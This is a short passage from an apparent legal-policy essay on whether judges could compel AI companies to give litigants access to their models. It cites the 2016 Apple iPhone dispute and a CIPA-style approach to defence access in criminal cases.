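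It is also unclear whether a judge could require an AI company to provide its model for a lawsuit it isn't part of. A subpoena can demand existing records or an inspection, but providing a model could mean weeks of service, which is a different kind of demand. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the request before the courts settled the question. A company that agreed in advance to accept judges' appointments would avoid a similar dispute.

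In criminal cases, a judge could instead put pressure on the prosecution, as the Classified Information Procedures Act does. Suppose prosecutors used Mythos to link a piece of malware to a defendant, but Anthropic or the government refused to let an independent defence expert use the same version. The judge could exclude the analysis unless the expert got access on reasonable conditions, which would give prosecutors a strong reason to help arrange it.
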